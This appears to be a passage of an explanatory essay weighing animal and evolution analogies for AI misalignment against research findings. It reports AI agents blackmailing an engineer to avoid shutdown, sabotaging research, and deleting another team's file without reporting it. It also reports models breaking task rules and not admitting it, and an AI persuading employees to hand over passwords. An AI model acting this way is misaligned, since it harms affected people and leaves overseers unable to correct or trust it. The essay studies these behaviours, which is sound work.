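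Making the AI twice as persuasive, so that 2% agree, would raise this from 9% to about 17%. If employees reported twice as often, it would fall from 9% to about 5%. Neither experiment measured how often people report a suspicious request, and both left out payment, which was MIRI's answer to the problem of the cat. Paying a courier to deliver a parcel doesn't require changing the courier's opinions first.

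## Do comparisons with animals and evolution show what an AI would want?

An AI that could talk an employee into handing over a password would be dangerous only if it tried to do so. The goals step of the risk argument is the claim that some capable systems will be misaligned. Many of the stories used to support it compare AI to an animal or training to evolution. People who expect AI to behave well draw their own comparisons with toasters, maps and well-raised children.

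### Why a chimpanzee?

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, argued against treating most of these comparisons as arguments. He listed ten. Stuart Russell had compared building advanced AI to inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves, and Geoffrey Hinton had compared it to nuclear weapons. Norbert Wiener had used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. Barnett complained that such images give listeners a detailed picture of how AI works that no credible model supports.

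He distinguishes three uses of analogies. The first two are to explain an unfamiliar idea and to evoke a picture, and he accepts both as long as nobody mistakes the analogy for evidence. The third is to give one example from a reference class, but then he wants the writer to collect all the examples in that class.

Barnett's main example of selective choice is a comparison that Ajeya Cotra repeated in an interview, which likens training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming when small but could maul its keeper as an adult, however well the keeper treated it. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. He grants that the chimpanzee illustrates how a friendly-looking system could be misaligned, but not that it shows this is likely.

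One reader answered that the golden retriever is the more selectively chosen example, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species. Barnett replied that developers select AI systems for good behaviour, whereas nobody breeds chimpanzees for it.

Barnett replies that people who raise a young chimpanzee control its upbringing but not its genes, which come from wild ancestors, whereas dog breeders changed what their animals inherit. This difference matters because AI developers adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that store everything it has learned, so training is more like breeding than like raising a chimpanzee. But breeders can select only for behaviour they see, and a puppy doesn't work out that it is being selected and behave well for that reason. An AI system that can recognise a test might do so, which makes the golden retriever a poor guide to such a system.

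### In defence of analogies

One reply to Barnett is that analogies help people find out quickly where they disagree. The chimpanzee and dog examples support this, since it took only a few sentences to trace the disagreement to whether training changes a system's nature or only its outward behavior. Another reply is that writers should keep their analogies but present each with a plausible rival and explain which is closer to AI. This is the opposite-story test again, and a writer applying it would have presented the retriever alongside the chimpanzee from the start.

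A third reply is that Barnett also relies on a picture to shape readers' intuitions. In what he calls a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, AIs are born into our society, fill human-shaped roles, share our concepts and befriend hundreds of millions of people. A critic pointed out that this makes readers think of children. If the passage had first described the AIs as inscrutable minds trained on a snapshot of the internet, it would sound sinister that they were everywhere and made friends with everyone.

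Barnett answered that he had offered the passage as a deliberately evocative picture, not an argument. That is fair, but the word "straightforward" still depends on the disputed assumption that much more capable systems will resemble today's chatbots, which are mostly helpful.

Barnett's standard is right for anyone who uses an analogy to say how likely misalignment is, but it would be too strict for someone making a single limited point. Physicists, for example, compare electromagnetic waves to waves on a string, and what the string is made of doesn't matter to the comparison.

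### Evolution and contraception

The most influential comparison is with evolution. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both of MIRI, have used it for years. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever traits left our ancestors with more surviving descendants.
2. It produced people who want sex, sweet food and the respect of others, because these desires used to lead to descendants. It didn't produce people who want as many descendants as possible.
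3. When technology gave people new options, they followed their desires and not the purpose that had shaped them. They use contraception, for example.
4. Training an AI likewise favours whatever inner workings produce good scores.
5. So an AI may come to want things that merely accompanied good scores in training, and may pursue them at our expense once it has new options.

Line 4 is the bridging premise. Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the comparison with evolution to warn against the intuition that developers who keep selecting for friendly AIs will end up with friendly AIs, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* explains. Soares also used the comparison on the podcast Clearer Thinking, when the host asked why the helpfulness of ChatGPT and Claude shouldn't give us hope. He expects AIs to use the world's resources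 for their own ends, with human deaths as a side effect rather than a result of hatred.

Soares also draws a conclusion about timing. Human abilities grew very suddenly by evolutionary standards. He expects an AI's abilities to leap in a similar way, revealing that its good behaviour was shallow. People in the field call this the "sharp left turn".

The human case shows that selection for one thing can produce minds that want another. It is less clear how badly evolution failed. There are more than eight billion people, so humans have reproduced very successfully so far, although birth rates in most rich countries are now too low to keep their populations steady.

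Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't make them want fitness itself. A language model, by contrast, has processed a lot of writing about what people want before anyone trains it to be helpful, which might make the intended goal easier to instil. But a model can understand a goal without having it, just as biologists can understand genetic fitness and still use contraception.

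### A fresh training run

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects line 4. Each human brain does its own learning from birth, and nobody alive today grew up among our distant ancestors. In the contraception story, Pope therefore regards a person in a modern city as a fresh training run on new data, not as a system that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another. Two runs on different data will naturally produce different behaviour, and that difference doesn't tell us whether a single trained model will change its behaviour after release.

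Pope adds that evolution works on two levels, unlike the way developers train AI. Natural selection adjusts the genes, and the brain then learns by itself. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second over a generation of 20 years, which comes to

2 × 3.15 × 10⁷ × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

for each step that natural selection takes. In most animals, almost everything the brain has learned is lost when it dies. If humans managed to pass on even one part in 10,000 through culture, their knowledge would grow over 100,000 times as fast as their genes could improve. That, according to Pope, is why human abilities took off. AI developers have no such hidden reserve, because they already put most of their computing power into one big training run instead of millions of small ones that they then delete.

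Pope illustrates this with an intuition pump of his own. A car maker called EVO-Inc. sells cars that sometimes explode. Investigators discover that insane space clowns run the company and have fitted the cars with armed landmines instead of hubcaps. Pope concludes that other car makers have practically nothing to learn from EVO-Inc.

### What the defenders answer

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* changes one detail of the story so that EVO-Inc. led the market and built the world's best cars until recently. The landmines would then be valuable evidence about how far to trust car makers. Pope's version is persuasive because the clowns are so unlike real engineers that nobody would expect to learn from them. The dispute is about whether evolution is that unlike AI training.

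The response's next point is that the idea of a fresh training run gives little comfort, even if we accept it. If people's desires depend on the data and conditions of their upbringing, an AI's goals will presumably depend on the details of its training. Developers change those details with every new and more capable model. They would need to know which details matter, and the human case gives little reason to think they know this.

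The response also argues that if people had consciously devoted themselves to spreading their genes, it would have been odd not to find this reassuring about training. The fact that they did not must therefore be at least slightly worrying.

How worrying it is depends on how surprising it was. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone who knew nothing about human desires gave AI misalignment a 30% chance. She was 80% sure that people would turn out not to care about genetic fitness, and would have lowered her estimate to 20% if they had cared. Her two possible new estimates, weighted by how likely she thought each outcome was, have to average 30%. If x is her estimate after learning the truth, then

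0.8x + 0.2 × 20% = 30%, so x = 32.5%.

So Pope is wrong that evolution provides no evidence, but it may provide very little. If his two-level account explains why people care so little about their genes, we should have expected this outcome whether or not AI training tends to go wrong.

### Would selection make an AI selfish?

A different argument from evolution predicts that an AI would fight for its own survival. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) introduces it with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who splits an enchanted broom with an axe, only for both halves to keep fetching water. Darwin's theory makes the story more frightening, because the copies best at avoiding destruction survive. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, says that for similar reasons, intelligent aliens would plausibly share human vices such as selfishness and a hunger for power. Optimists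 reply that the analogy fails for AI because people design it.

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Boudry contrasts language models with a moth that has deceptive markings on its wings. The moth has no intentions, but its genes benefit from the deception because they spread if it works. Boudry argues that a language model already in use doesn't benefit in this way, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

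This is a reason to doubt that a drive to survive will appear by itself, but a weaker reason to doubt that models will deceive. A moth's markings result from past selection, and they would fool a bird just as well in a zoo where the moth could not breed. Similarly, if training rewarded a model for fooling the program that scored it, the model might go on fooling people whether or not it gained anything.

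The two arguments from evolution also conflict to some extent. According to one, an AI won't pursue what training selected for, just as people don't pursue genetic fitness, while according to the other, selection will favour survival, so the AI will pursue it. Someone who uses both needs to explain when each applies.

### Toasters, maps and children

People who think of AI as a tool may point out that no toaster has ever turned against its owner. Cotra answered a similar comparison, with Google Maps, in the same interview. Programmers decided what Google Maps should do and wrote code to do it, whereas developers train an AI model without writing the rules it will follow. A toaster is safe because somebody designed every part of it for a known purpose. AI lacks this connection between design and safety, so the analogy fails the first of Bartha's conditions. Barnett agrees that the analogy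 is bad but says the most thoughtful optimists don't use it.

The well-raised child is a better comparison, since children also learn most of what they do. Pope thinks learning within a lifetime is much more informative about AI than evolution is. But good parenting works partly because children already tend to care about approval and fairness, and an untrained model has no such tendencies. It may acquire a substitute from pretraining, when it learns to predict human writing.

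Changing other details of the child-raising story favours different sides. Unlike parents, who can't edit a child's brain, developers can adjust every parameter of a model. But an AI could outwit everyone who checks on it, and developers could make a million copies of it before finding out how it turned out. The comparison should also include well-raised children who grew up to commit fraud.

### How often do trained models cheat?

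Mechanize, a company that Barnett co-founded, replied to the 2025 book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The reply objects that the book presents an extended metaphor and no theory that data could refute. The objection is right about the book's claims about systems that don't exist yet. But the evolution story and its rivals also suggest how today's models should behave, and researchers have begun to measure that behavior.

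The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

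| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise enough that the order near the top could easily change. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Neither the imprecision nor Gray Swan's business with developers could explain a nearly eightyfold difference between the best and worst models.

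The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on the results, gives rates from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures, because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some. The models didn't always admit to breaking the rules when researchers asked them. AISI thinks cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, not only on how capable it is. It also warns that cheating doesn't imply a human-like intention to deceive.

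An AI agent's behaviour depends on its setting as well as its model. In the networks that Vaid studied, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

None of this shows that any model wants power. An agent that deletes another team's file to finish its task has put the task ahead of people's interests, but it may have no goal that lasts beyond the task.

### Which training carries over?

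The evolution story is mainly about what happens when a system meets situations unlike its training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this using fictional dilemmas in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). In one, an AI learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Others tempt it to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that earlier models had resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

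Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured the amount of training text in tokens and averaged the rate of misbehaviour over the three kinds of dilemma.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its values | 30 million | 3% |
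| More examples of that kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Plain examples did surprisingly poorly given how closely they resembled the test. Examples with reasons did far better on the test, but Kutasov and colleagues found that training on near-copies of the dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Training on conversations in which a person faces the dilemma and the AI only helps her think about it carried over best, improving the AI's own conduct on both the test and the audits.

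The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In a final step, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

The researchers think the blackmail came mostly from pretraining. Anthropic's alignment training at the time consisted mainly of chat, with almost no cases in which the model used tools on its own. In those cases, Claude seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. Two findings support this explanation. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another set of experiments, training on both documents about the constitution and new stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

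Similarly, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that models given identical alignment training could develop different values if they had first been trained on documents describing different values. What a model learns from examples therefore depends partly on what it learned earlier.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods wouldn't necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Faisal mentions another Anthropic study, from August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Models can therefore carry over bad lessons from training as well as good ones. The audits can't rule out dangerous behaviour in situations that nobody has tested, and a model might do better on fictional dilemmas because it has become better at recognising them as tests.

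### Did any analogy predict this?

The storytellers made few precise predictions, so it is easy to be too generous to them when working out now what they should have expected. The comparison below between the main pictures and the results carries that risk.

| Picture | What it suggests | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Good behaviour in training fails in new situations | Often true, but advice on dilemmas carried over well |
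| Chimpanzee | An older nature shows through the training | Partly true, but new stories changed that nature |
| Golden retriever | Selection for good behaviour makes it dependable | True of some models and false of others |
| Toaster or Google Maps | The system does only what its designers specified | False |
| Well-raised child | Reasons carry over better than drill | True in the tests at Anthropic |

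The evolution analogy fits some of the evidence. Chat training that had seemed adequate failed when models began to act on their own, and training on near-copies of a test mostly improved results on that test. But the analogy gives no reason to expect that 3 million tokens of advice would work as well as 85 million tokens of practice on tasks close to the test, because evolution can't explain anything to the creatures it shapes.

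The child analogy fits better on that point, since parents and teachers have long believed that children who understand a rule apply it more widely than children who only obey it. It fits less well on the effect of names, because being called Alex doesn't make a well-raised child much more likely to blackmail people.

The analogy on Barnett's list that best fits the effect of names is Yudkowsky's description of an AI as an unseen actress who is playing a friendly character for now. Kutasov and colleagues found that the model behaved worse when the scenario gave it a different role. But these experiments don't show that the model has a self behind the role, as the actress does. It may have switched from one learned character to another.

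None of the comparisons predicted that cheating would range from 0.8% to 62.8%. They treat "AI" as if it were one species, while the measurements suggest that models built in broadly similar ways can behave very differently. What each developer rewarded would probably have been a better guide than any comparison with an animal. Pope's idea of a fresh training run is useful here, but it isn't reassuring, because a good result for one model is only limited evidence about the next. Gray Swan dates Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon six days apart, yet Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often.
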